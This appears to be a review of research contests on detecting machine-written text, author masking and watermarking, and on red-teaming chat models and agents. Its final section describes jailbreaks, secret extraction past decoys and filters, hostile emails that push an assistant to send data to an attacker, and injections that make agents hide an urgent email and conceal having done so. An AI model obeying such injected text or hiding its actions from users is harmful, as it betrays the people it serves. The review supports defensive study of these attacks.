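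Even with preparation, one entry caught only 3.2% of ordinary machine-written texts. Flagging 5% of all texts at random would have caught about 5% of them.

Dugan and colleagues noticed two techniques among the stronger entries. Pangram ran every text through a clean-up program, which can remove invisible spaces or correct unusual spellings. Three of the top four teams concentrated their training on examples that were difficult for their detectors.

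Cleaning up a text can't undo a paraphrase or a synonym swap, because nothing in the text shows what the original words were. On average, the entries and the organisers' four baselines caught 69.5% of undisguised texts, 61.3% of those with synonyms swapped in and 60.6% of paraphrases. They caught only 49.2% of texts with homoglyphs, although the entrants had the program that inserted them.

Some disguises made machine-written text easier to detect. Adding invisible spaces raised the share caught by an old OpenAI detector from 56% to 99.9%, and by Binoculars from 79% to 99%, presumably because the texts became even less like ordinary human writing by these detectors' measures. Other detectors did much worse on the same disguise, so an attacker would need to know which kind of detector to expect.

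### Did the detectors learn shortcuts?

The high scores may come partly from flaws in the benchmark. Dugan and colleagues found that all the machine-written recipes had numbered steps, while none of the human ones did. Many human-written abstracts contained line breaks that the machine versions lacked. A detector could use such differences without learning anything about how language models write.

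Removing the most obvious examples and retraining a simple detector lowered its score from 92.7% to 89.7%. The drop is small, but subtler differences may remain. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, points out that a model with only 4 million parameters had nearly matched much larger detectors at ranking machine texts above human ones on RAID, with a ROC-AUC of 0.967. Such a small model probably relies on superficial features.

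Another problem is that some entrants may have trained on the human texts in the test, since the organisers had told them where to find more material from the same sources. Dugan and colleagues think this probably mattered little, because those sources are very large and the machine-written test texts had never been public.

They also argue that a test with known models and disguises is fairly realistic. Most of the text a commercial detector receives probably comes from a few popular models, so its developer can prepare for them. But the models in RAID, which range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are all old now, and a developer has to learn about a disguise before preparing for it. The contest also left out two disguises that ordinary users can easily try: asking the model to write less like a machine, and using a program that promises to "humanise" text.

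### From pairs to single texts

The Voight-Kampff contests between PAN's builders and ELOQUENT's breakers test detectors against disguises that the builders haven't seen. Webis' *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Authorship Verification* (2024), a set of slides from the organisers, traces the name to the film *Blade Runner*, in which investigators use a Voight-Kampff machine to identify artificial humans.

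In 2024, the detectors received pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and had to identify which was which. *Overview of PAN 2024* (2024) counts 70 test datasets, including those from ELOQUENT. The task proved easy, and the top team had a ROC-AUC of 0.961. Of the disguises in that first contest, only drastic limits on text length had much effect. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) notes that only one of the four breaker entries fooled the detectors more often than unmodified GPT-3.5 text.

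Detection is easier when the detector is given a pair of texts, one human and one machine-written, because it only has to score the machine text higher. If it gives the human text 0.7 and the machine text 0.8, it gets the pair right. But a teacher with one essay has no pair to compare, so the detector has to use a fixed threshold. If it flags everything above 0.5, it wrongly flags the human text as well.

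The organisers had ranked seven versions of the task by difficulty, and in 2025 they moved from the easiest to the hardest, in which a detector judges a single text with no other text to compare it to. The human texts in the main test were 19th-century novels, news articles and short essays in which volunteers described their neighbourhoods. Fourteen language models wrote counterparts from summaries of these texts, with instructions to match the original style. The test had about 5,400 texts, including disguised ones that the entrants had not seen.

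Bevendorff and colleagues report results for 24 detectors and three baselines. The mean score combines five measures, including C@1, which gives partial credit for declining to answer. These are some of the results, with teams listed by surname:

| Detector | Mean score | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Valdez-Valenzuela | 0.929 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
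| Liu | 0.928 | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| Baseline: counts words and phrases | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Huang | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
| Baseline: Binoculars | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

Macko's detector was far ahead of the others. It used Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, which Macko trained on texts that included some with homoglyphs. To choose the final version, Macko tested candidates on 2,000 texts from 18 other datasets in seven languages. This favoured a version that worked on unfamiliar text over one that fitted only the contest's examples.

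The other teams' results were less impressive. The second-place team scored only 0.007 higher than a baseline that counts words and phrases. The organisers write that eight entries beat this baseline, but one of the eight matched it exactly on every measure, so it was probably the same program.

The mean score can be a poor guide because it does not include the false positive rate, which the organisers list separately. Huang's detector flagged every human text as machine-written and still ranked above Binoculars. It did tend to give machine texts higher scores than human ones, so a different threshold would have made it much more useful.

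### Which disguises worked in 2025?

The PAN organisers tried seven disguises of their own:

| Disguise | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|
| Automatic paraphrase by a program called DIPPER | Very strong |
| Writing like a 7-year-old, with or without a list of points to cover | Strong |
| Unusual word order | Moderate |
| Alliteration, irrelevant words in the request, or more random word choice | Little or none |

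Of these, only DIPPER affected Macko's detector, which missed 42% of the paraphrased texts. But DIPPER often damaged the texts badly, producing long runs of blank space and punctuation, and sometimes what looked like random characters. The organisers tried several settings without satisfactory results, then used a simple program to remove some of the repeated characters. A human reader would have rejected many of these texts, so the 42% does not show how often a usable paraphrase would escape detection.

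Imitating a child's writing leaves the text readable but limits its uses. A university student could not hand in an essay that seems to come from a 7-year-old, even if the detector classified it as human-written.

The three most effective kinds of disguise worked even better against the ten best detectors than against the whole field. Bevendorff and colleagues see this as a sign that the leading systems had overfitted, or adapted too closely, to the kinds of text in their training data. A detector's rank on familiar text is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a new disguise.

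The detectors still mostly recognised human writing as human when the writers had disguised their style. But this result comes from only 72 texts, written for an earlier experiment in which some volunteers tried to hide who they were. They wrote before today's language models existed, so they had no reason to avoid sounding like a machine.

The organisers had expected trouble with OpenAI's o1 model, whose texts they kept out of the training data. In their previous research, o1's texts had been much harder to recognise for detectors trained on other models. This time the detectors, including the baseline from the earlier research, caught them easily. The organisers suggest that training on GPT-4.5 may have helped or that 300 texts were too few, but they have not settled the question.

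### What the breakers achieved

The ELOQUENT breakers did not have to rely on disguises chosen by the organisers. They received summaries of 22 human-written texts, ranging from Norse mythology to a Nobel Peace Prize speech, and had a language model write about 500 words from each. Five teams submitted the ten sets in the results. The detectors missed some kinds of text far more often than others:

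| Breakers' texts | Average share that detectors took for human |
|---|---|
| Translated into Hindi and back by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 62.5% |
| Translated back and forth by Qwen3-8B | 60.9% |
| Written with GPT-2 | 46.5% |
| Homoglyphs | 42.8% |
| Translated into Hindi and back by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 27.6% |
| Written in the voice of an invented person | 8.1% |

Telling a model to write as a particular person hardly helped disguise its text. The average detector misclassified 8% of those texts, but also 15% of the real human texts.

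GPT-2 dates from 2019 and writes much worse than the other models here, yet it came third. Fooling a detector therefore seems to depend less on writing well than on writing in a way the detector has not learned to recognise. The translated texts also suggest this. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes the texts from the winning team's Hindi method as awkward and repetitive, with grammatical errors.

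Most detectors scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the texts from the ELOQUENT breakers, clearly below their usual results. Macko's, the best detector, was again the exception and did well.

False alarms matter just as much to anyone who uses a detector. Most detectors flagged two human texts as possibly machine-written: an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to large language models published in 2025. The treaty dates from 1992, so no language model can have written it. Its formal, repetitive legal language may have looked machine-made, and the text probably appears many times in language models' training data.

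The two difficult texts can't account for all the false alarms on these 22 texts, although Bevendorff and colleagues say they do. Even if every detector had flagged both and no others, the false positive rate would have been 9% (2 ÷ 22), not the 15% they report. Huang's detector also flagged every human text. The treaty and the article may well have been the worst cases.

### When people and AI write together

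Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by a machine. A student might draft an essay and ask a chat model to improve the grammar, or edit a draft that the model wrote. In a second PAN task in 2025, systems had to sort texts into six categories, none of which was purely machine-written.

The best system had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. It was a smaller version of Macko's detector. Its results varied greatly between categories:

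| Category | Training texts | Test texts | Share the winner recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 75,270 | 34,509 | 63% |
| Human-written, then machine-polished | 95,398 | 43,154 | 85% |
| Machine-written, then machine-disguised | 91,232 | 25,234 | 68% |
| Started by a person, continued by a machine | 10,740 | 22,802 | 74% |
| Human and machine passages mixed | 14,910 | 12,500 | 95% |
| Machine-written, then human-edited | 1,368 | 2,557 | 2% |

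The winner recognised only 61 of the 2,557 texts that a machine had written and a person had edited. It classified most of them as human drafts polished by a machine or as disguised machine texts, and 425 as fully human. Every other team recognised less than 10% of the edited machine texts. Human editing may hide the traces of machine writing, but the systems also had very few examples to learn from.

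The winner also labelled a third of the fully human texts as machine-polished. Such errors could have serious consequences in a school that bans AI help, though they are partly due to how the categories were defined. One of the test datasets contained human texts in which a language model had changed as little as 1% of the words. Their official label was still "machine-polished", but in many of them nobody could reliably tell that a machine had been involved.

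The 95% result for mixed texts may be misleading because all the mixed texts in the test came from a single dataset, which used only one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. A system could have learned to recognise that kind of text rather than the change between human and machine passages.

Accuracy varied widely with the source of the text. The winner correctly classified 97% of the texts in one set of academic peer reviews, but only 40% of the 1,115 texts that the organisers collected from their own everyday use of AI, which included emails, reports and presentations. No system classified even half of these everyday texts correctly. The baseline's average recall across the categories fell from 69% on the development data to 48% outside it. A school or employer that receives many kinds of writing should expect results closer to the lower figures.

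### Did the balance shift in 2026?

The third Voight-Kampff contest ended with presentations in Jena on 24 September 2026, according to the programme in PAN's *Shared Tasks*. The organisers had again made the task harder. They told the language models to imitate a specific human author and warned entrants to expect new models or unknown disguises. On the practice data, however, the baseline that counts words and phrases had a mean score of 0.978, so high scores there did little to show which detectors were better.

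Thorat's best detector came second with a mean score of 0.974. The second-place score in 2025 was 0.929. The tests were different, so the higher score doesn't prove that detectors improved, but the leading detectors clearly still did well.

Thorat's preparation shows how much the choice of training data matters. Small detectors, each trained on a different dataset, did well on similar texts but often badly on others. One had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on its own dataset and 0.64 on another, where random guessing would give 0.5. Thorat had five such detectors classify each possible training text and left out the texts that several of them confidently misclassified. Some of these texts probably had wrong labels or were so unusual that training on them would have misled the final detector.

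Thorat then trained two larger models on what remained. They scored 0.882 and 0.96, a wide gap for two detectors with the same training data. Finally, Thorat adjusted the better model's confidence scores to reflect how likely it was to be right, which raised its result from 0.96 to 0.974. The contest rewards accurate confidence, so part of this gain may not come from catching more machine text.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026 (2026)* reports a similar problem from a related PAN task on the reasoning of AI models. Features that identified particular models worked very well in training but never appeared in texts from unfamiliar subject areas. Measures of vocabulary and of how much a text can be compressed remained usable. The team therefore built its Voight-Kampff detector from 44 features that aren't specific to any one model or kind of writing.

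The breakers also made progress. Galat and Rizoiu report that their team took the top five places on a leaderboard where lower scores rank higher, with scores from 0.144 to 0.308. The tenth-place score was 0.926. They do not define the score. If it is the average probability detectors assigned to a text being machine-written, the detectors usually mistook the leading texts for human writing.

Their own experiments help explain how this could happen. They first trained new detectors on the disguises that won in 2025, and these detectors missed at most 2.5% of texts disguised that way. But their figures imply that the same detectors missed between half and three quarters of undisguised machine-written texts, depending on which model wrote them. If so, the detectors had learned to spot the old disguise rather than machine writing in general.

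Galat and Rizoiu then had Claude Opus 4.7 write in literary styles that were rare in the detectors' training data. In the most successful version, a detector trained on the 2025 disguises missed 80% of the texts. To fix this, they added to the training data about 1,000 passages that people had written in a similar style, but the share missed rose slightly, to 85%. The extra passages may have led the detector to accept the style without helping it distinguish human from machine writing in that style.

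That disguise was much less effective against three other detectors, which were trained only on the 2025 contest data and missed 19% of the texts on average. Most of the styles that worked against these three failed against the retrained detector, so a service that combined both types of detector could have caught many texts that one type alone would miss. But a later disguise, which changed the form of the text as well as its style, got 65% of texts past the retrained detector and at least 97% past each of the other three.

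These figures come from only 20 topics, and the contest suited this kind of disguise because many of its topics called for literary or historical writing. The later disguise failed completely on an essay of music criticism, where the structure of the argument seems to have revealed that a machine wrote it. Galat and Rizoiu's results are therefore better evidence about fiction than about student essays or business reports. They also used language models, not people, to judge whether the texts seemed natural.

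Tommasel and Rodriguez trained a small language model to avoid detection. They had no access to the contest's detectors, so they trained it against a smaller copy of Macko's winning 2025 detector. The trained model got 98.5% of its texts past this stand-in, compared with 1.5% before training, but their entries finished sixth and seventh in the contest. The model had learned to write shorter, simpler texts with a smaller vocabulary, which worked very well against the stand-in but less well against other detectors.

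The breakers' texts therefore seem to give detectors more trouble than in 2024, when they gave hardly any, but machine text in general does not. The 2025 mean score gave equal weight to 11 groups of texts, only one of which came from the breakers, so a detector could fail badly on that group and still rank high. If the 2026 score worked the same way, Thorat's detector must have scored at least 0.71 on the breakers' texts to reach 0.974 overall. Some detectors may thus have coped with disguises that fooled most others, as Macko's did the year before.

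## Can software be misled about who wrote a text?

PAN's Voight-Kampff contests test whether software can tell if a person or a machine wrote a text. From 2016 to 2018, PAN also ran contests in which participants disguised texts so that software would no longer connect them with their author. In another PAN contest, in 2026, participants hid marks in texts and had to find them again after the organisers changed the wording.

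### Disguising an author's style

Authorship verification software judges whether the same person wrote two texts. It relies on writing habits, such as a preference for "it's" over "it is" or for long sentences. An employer could use it to compare an anonymous complaint with staff emails. In PAN's author-masking task, participants submitted programs meant to rewrite a text so that such a comparison fails.

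Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, explain the three criteria for a good disguise:

- It is *safe* if nobody can trace the new text to its author.
- It is *sound* if the new text means the same as the original.
- It is *sensible* if the new text is well written and doesn't look odd.

Safety alone would be easy to achieve, since a program could replace the whole text with random words.

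Over three years, participants submitted seven masking programs. The organisers tested them against 44 verifiers from PAN's earlier authorship contests. The masking programs disguised texts only in cases where "same author" was the right answer. An attack succeeded if it changed a verifier's answer from "same author" to "different authors".

At first, the organisers calculated the share of each verifier's correct answers that a disguise overturned, then averaged these shares. This gave too much credit for fooling bad verifiers. If a verifier had recognised only two authors, fooling it once counted as much as fooling a verifier that had recognised 40 authors 20 times. In 2018 the organisers therefore introduced a points system:

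*points for an overturned answer = effectiveness × coverage × unambiguity*

Effectiveness is twice the verifier's accuracy minus one, so a verifier that does no better than guessing scores 0. Coverage is 1 for a verifier unlike any other and about a third for each of three near-identical ones. Unambiguity is the share of verifiers that got the original case right, weighted by each verifier's importance.

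Suppose a verifier is 80% accurate and unlike the others, and the case has an unambiguity of 0.9. A masking program that fools it earns 0.6 × 1 × 0.9, or 0.54 points. Fooling an equally distinctive verifier with 55% accuracy on a case with an unambiguity of 0.5 earns 0.05. The program loses points, calculated the same way, if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

A program that overturned every correct answer would have earned 1,093 points. The best program, which Castro and colleagues entered in 2017, earned about 43% of that. The share of correct answers it overturned is slightly different, because some answers count for more than others and the program lost points for its own mistakes. The seven programs rank in the same order under both scoring methods.

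The coverage term also makes cheating harder. Without it, a participant could submit many copies of a verifier that their own masking program easily fools. Potthast and colleagues tested this by adding 40 slightly altered copies of existing verifiers, which left the order of the masking programs unchanged on every dataset. Adding 40 verifiers that guessed at random made two programs swap places on each of two datasets. A cleverer participant could hide a mark in the disguised texts and submit a verifier that answers "different authors" whenever it finds the mark. The organisers would have to spot and remove such a verifier.

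### Safety against text quality

A human assessor read three texts from each program without knowing which program had produced them, and graded how well they read. The assessor then compared them with the originals to check the meaning:

| Team | Year | How well it reads (1 = excellent, 5 = fail) | Meaning preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and Savoy | 2018 | 1–2 | Passable |
| Mansoorizadeh and colleagues | 2016 | 2 | Correct to passable |
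| Castro and colleagues | 2017 | 2–3 | Incorrect |
| Rahgouy and colleagues | 2018 | 3 | Passable |
| Mihaylova and colleagues | 2016 | 4 | Incorrect |
| Bakhteev and Khazov | 2017 | 4 | Incorrect |
| Keswani and colleagues | 2016 | 5 | Incorrect |

Castro's program was the safest, and its texts were fairly readable, but they no longer meant the same as the originals. Kocher and Savoy's program had the best grade for readability and was the least safe. It applied 20 cautious rules, such as replacing "in fact" with "actually" or "very good" with "excellent", and otherwise changed little. It also reordered sentences, probably because of a programming error, which made some passages hard to follow.

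Rahgouy's program made bigger changes to the text, splitting and joining sentences and replacing words with similar ones. Some passages read very well, but others nearly stated the opposite of the original. Neither of the 2018 programs was among the three safest.

Potthast and colleagues conclude that no program was yet both safe and faithful to the text. One person graded three texts per program, with spot checks on others, so the grades can't distinguish between programs with similar results. The contrast between Castro's program and Kocher and Savoy's is clearer.

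All seven programs predate today's language models, which paraphrase far more fluently than rules and synonym lists. The trade-off has probably become less severe, but these scores don't measure how well a modern paraphrase would work against modern verification software.

### How a synonym watermark works

A watermark is evidence that someone adds to a text on purpose. Bevendorff and colleagues explain that many AI companies now embed invisible watermarks in their models' output because detecting AI text by its style has limits. Their 2026 contest used existing political speeches instead of new model output, so the same methods could also help authenticate human-written text.

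Text watermarking is older than language models. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a newer watermark, traces it to work in 1995 that altered characters or spacing. Later systems replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences, for example by putting them in the passive voice.

In a simple synonym watermark, a secret key selects one word from each pair of synonyms. Suppose it selects "start" over "begin", "large" over "big", "help" over "assist" and "buy" over "purchase". The original sentence is:

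- "We must start a big programme to assist families who want to buy a home."

Two of the four words, "start" and "buy", already match the key. The program changes the other two:

- "We must start a large programme to help families who want to buy a home."

Now all four match. To detect the mark, a program needs the key but not the original text. It counts the matches and checks whether there are more than chance would produce. If both words in each pair are equally common, an ordinary sentence has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four times, so one sentence proves little. For *n* word choices, the strength of the evidence is

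*z = (matches − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)*

A speech with 100 such choices would match about 50 times by chance. If it matches 80 times, *z* is (80 − 50) ÷ 5, or 6, which is extremely unlikely without a watermark. If someone then rewrites the speech by choosing randomly from the pair for half of the 100 words, about 65 will match and *z* will fall to 3, which is still strong evidence of a watermark.

A watermark is easier to remove from a shorter text. With 25 choices and 20 matches, *z* falls from 3 to about 1.5 after the same rewrite. About 7% of unmarked texts would score 1.5 or higher by chance.

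Real speeches complicate the calculation, because people use some synonyms much more than others and repeat their favourite words. The titles of talks in PAN's programme show that two teams in the contest used synonyms. Aimoment added a synonym watermark to finished text, and JRC-GENESIS combined signals in the sentence structure with synonyms chosen using a key. Aimoment's title also mentions "type-level detection", which presumably means that the team's program counts each distinct word once, however often a speaker repeats it.

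### Finding the mark after an attack

According to PAN's *Text Watermarking* (2026), the organisers ran each entry on new speeches, attacked the watermarked texts with changes "of varying severity" and then ran the entry's detector. The changes were automatic, but PAN's description doesn't name them. The overall score was

*score = text similarity × balanced accuracy*

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of watermarked texts that the detector recognises and the share of unmarked texts that it correctly clears. Text similarity is the higher of two measures that compare the watermarked text with the original before the attack. BLEU measures shared words and phrases, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meaning.

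The organisers' presentation was on PAN's programme for 23 September 2026. The leaderboard lists seven entries and a baseline:

| Entry | Balanced accuracy | BERTScore | BLEU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeyang | 0.824 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.818 |
| aimoment, first entry | 0.785 | 0.988 | 0.904 | 0.775 |
| A team called "team" | 0.773 | 0.987 | 0.857 | 0.762 |
| JRC-GENESIS, first entry | 0.785 | 0.969 | 0.642 | 0.761 |
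| aimoment, second entry | 0.753 | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.734 |
| alex-csed-3n | 0.819 | 0.887 | 0.071 | 0.727 |
| JRC-GENESIS, second entry | 0.720 | 0.952 | 0.572 | 0.686 |
| KGW baseline | 0.720 | 0.880 | 0.014 | 0.633 |

Every entry beat the baseline, but the scores make the entries look better than they are. A program that left the text unchanged and guessed whether it had a watermark would score about 0.5, because its text similarity would be perfect and its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

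The winner's balanced accuracy of 82.4% is also compatible with quite different error rates. Its detector might have recognised 82.4% of the marked texts and wrongly flagged 17.6% of the unmarked ones, or recognised only 65.8% and wrongly flagged 1%. A newspaper trying to prove where a speech came from could perhaps use the second detector, but hardly the first. The leaderboard doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds of error, or for mild and severe attacks.

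The detector from alex-csed-3n was almost as accurate as the winner's, but the entry's text similarity score, a BERTScore of 0.887, lowered it to sixth place. The penalty could have been much larger, because alex-csed-3n and the baseline had replaced nearly all of the original phrasing. BERTScore was higher than BLEU for every entry, so BLEU never counted. KGW was designed to favour certain words at each step while a language model is writing, so applying it to a finished speech presumably requires a model to rewrite the whole speech.

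Automatic measures can miss a serious change of meaning, as in the misinformation contest. In the masking contest, a person read some of the texts, and Potthast and colleagues concluded in 2018 that software was not yet good enough to replace a human reader. The watermarking score includes no human check.

### Which changes damage a watermark?

*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) tested Google's text watermark against paraphrasing, synonyms, rearranged passages, and translation into another language and back. Detection became much less accurate even after light paraphrasing or translation. *EntroBench* (2026) finds that ordinary editing by users who are not trying to remove a watermark can also weaken it substantially. It reports a trade-off between how easily software can detect the mark and the quality of the text, much like the one between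 safety and quality in the masking contest.

*Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarks with two detectors that look for an AI style, using three methods of disguising authorship as attacks. No detector was best in every setting. The style detectors did better on short texts, which have few words to carry a watermark. The watermark detectors did better when the attack replaced individual words.

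### Attackers in one contest, defenders in the other

The masking contest favoured the attackers. The verifiers were several years old by 2018, and their developers had not prepared them for disguised texts. PAN's organisers named four verifiers in advance in *Author Masking 2017* (2017) and linked to their code, so participants could test disguises as often as they liked. The best program still earned less than half of the possible points, which is good evidence that the masking methods of the time were weak.

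A higher score would have been less conclusive. An investigator who expects a disguise can look for signs of one or train a verifier on disguised texts. An author who wants to stay anonymous also has to fool whichever verifier the investigator uses, so an average over 44 verifiers gives little reassurance.

Participants in the watermarking contest were the defenders, and they had to finish their detectors before they knew what the attacks would be. This tests whether a watermark can survive changes its designer did not prepare for. But the organisers described a general set of attacks, not one tailored to each entry. Someone who knows that a watermark depends on synonyms can replace every such word at random without knowing the key, if they accept some clumsy wording. In the example of the 100 word choices, about 50 would then match, and the watermark would be gone. A determined opponent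 might therefore remove a watermark that passes PAN's test, and is unlikely to be stopped by one that fails it.

Neither contest covered forgery. The masking programs had to hide the real author but did not have to imitate a particular other writer. In the watermarking contest, nobody tried to make a detector find a mark in a text that should not have one. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, warn that current watermarks for language models offer limited protection against such false attribution.

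Making a watermark more robust can help a forger. Suppose a government watermarks its official speeches, and someone adds the word "not" to a crucial sentence. A watermark that survives heavy rewriting will also survive this change, so the detector will still identify the altered speech as official.

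## What happens when the public attacks chat models and agents?

A misinformation filter or a detector of AI-written text only classifies text. A chat model follows instructions, and an agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as email or a web browser, can also take actions. Attackers therefore try to make these systems do something they shouldn't, such as reveal a password or send an email the user never asked for.

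These attackers can write anything, whereas those in the earlier contests had to keep a text's official answer correct, which took a lot of checking. A program can often detect whether an attack worked, for example by looking for the password in the reply. If a contest has defending teams, the organisers also need to check that the defended systems are still useful, because a team could make its system very secure by having it refuse every request.

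### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a chat model to do what its developer has told it not to do, even if the result is harmless. Suppose a cooking website tells its assistant to discuss only food. If a user asks for a "recipe" for winning at chess and the assistant writes a guide to chess openings, the user has jailbroken it.

A prompt injection is an instruction contained in text that a model reads as data, such as a line on a film's web page telling AI assistants to praise the film. If a user asks for a summary of the page, the user is the victim and whoever wrote the line is the attacker.

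The line on the web page is an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text in. Researchers don't always separate direct injections from jailbreaks, and several contests accepted both.

### Making a chat model disobey

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the first large contest of this kind, in which more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for $37,500 in prizes. Each of ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. Participants had to make it print "I have been PWNED" (gaming slang for "beaten") or reveal a hidden key. They could choose between GPT-3, ChatGPT and FLAN-T5-XXL (an open model from Google), all of which are long obsolete.

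The organisers had followed the best practices of the time and believed their challenges were robust. Participants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the last one, which allowed only emojis as input and may have no solution.

The contest's success rate depends on which prompts are counted. On the practice page, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded, and the rate was almost the same for all three models. In the official entries, 83.2% of 41,596 prompts succeeded, because people mostly submitted prompts that had already worked.

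Schulhoff and colleagues conclude that defences consisting only of prompt instructions do not work. Asking a second model to check the first one's output can also fail, because an attacker can get the first model to write an instruction for the second.

The HackAPrompt organisers wrote the defences themselves, so a stronger defence might have held. A contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, tested this and returned to the build-and-break format. Teams first wrote defences for a six-character secret, then tried to extract each other's secrets. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts a defence could have: instructions to the model, a short program to filter its output, and a second language model to filter that output too. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama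 2. The organisers accepted 44 of 72 defences after checking that the models could still answer ordinary questions.

Attackers could practise on each defence as much as they liked before trying to extract the real secret. In the scored round, they had ten guesses per secret and lost 50 points for each chat they used. A secret lost 15% of its value whenever another team extracted it, so attackers earned more for breaking defences that few others could break.

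The attackers broke every defence at least once. They succeeded in 4% of the 137,063 chats, and 35 of the 65 attacking teams extracted at least one secret.

All three winning defences contained decoys, false secrets the model could give away. The best attackers noticed that the same strings kept turning up, concluded that they were fake and told the model to ignore them. Filters also failed, because attackers asked for the secret in a form that the filter did not detect. Some filters even helped attackers, because if a reply changed whenever it contained the real secret, a team could confirm a guess without using up one of its ten allowed guesses.

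Two of the three winning defence teams were also among the three best attackers. This fits the University of Maryland's earlier security contests, in which breakers who had also built a program found more flaws.

Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. The organisers' figures imply a success rate of about 3% for chats in which the attacker sent one message and about 11% for those in which they sent four to seven. Some of this difference may be because people continued the chats that were going well.

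### Hostile emails

LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft researchers helped organise, went beyond stealing a secret from a chat window by simulating an assistant that reads a user's email. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report 461,640 attempts by 839 participants in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

Participants wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a message to an address of the attacker's choice. In the most complex task, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defence they faced, and after each attempt they learned which steps had worked, but they could not see the assistant's reply. An attack had to get through every step, and few did. These are the results of the first phase:

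| Step | Emails that got this far |
|---|---|
| Participant submits an email | 371,000 |
| Assistant retrieves it | 362,000 |
| Defences fail to detect it | 180,000 |
| Assistant sends a message | 7,200 |
| The address is right | 6,100 |
| The content is right too | 3,000 |

Less than 1% of attempts succeeded. Emails with forceful commands were more likely to make the assistant send a message, but they were also easier to detect. The assistant sent a message in response to 19% of the emails that the defences detected and 4% of those they missed.

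### Attacks on agents with many tools

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, ran a month-long contest with 44 scenarios and a wider range of simulated tools, which allowed more kinds of damage than an email assistant with one tool. In one scenario, a medical assistant must not disclose other patients' records, and in another, a sales agent must not charge more than the legal price for insulin. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. AI judges decided whether an attack had worked, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes for AI safety.

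More than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and attackers made every model misbehave in every way that the contest tested. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2% respectively. These rates can't all be shares of total attempts, because the overall success rate was lower, so they are more useful for comparing the two kinds of attack than for measuring risk.

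Gray Swan's next contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, also required attackers to hide what they had done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, argue that most users look only at an agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks whether any emails are urgent. The attacker's email has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model usually judged whether the final answer revealed it.

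The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly half of those attempts failed because its answer revealed the attack.

The five contests had these overall results:

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
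|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 (practice page) | More than 2,800 people | 560,161 | 7.7% |
| SaTML, 2024 | 163 registered teams | 137,063 | 4.0% |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–2025 (first phase) | 621 people | 370,724 | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan agents, 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | 1.8 million | 3.4% |
| Gray Swan indirect injection, 2025 | 464 people | 271,588 | 3.2% |

The tasks became harder after 2023, so the lower rates since then don't prove that models became harder to fool. In HackAPrompt, an attack only had to make a model print a phrase. In LLMail-Inject, an attack had to succeed at several steps, and in the last contest it usually also had to stay hidden.

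Gray Swan has repeated the indirect-injection contest with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection AI, reports further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a larger contest, IPI Black, began in October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It targets agents set up the way companies deploy them.

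### One attempt or a hundred?

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

With a 1% chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 10% chance of success and a hundred give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Two sources give success rates for one attempt and for several. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has results from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has results for newer models on a test of indirect injections. The last column shows what the formula would predict:

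| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
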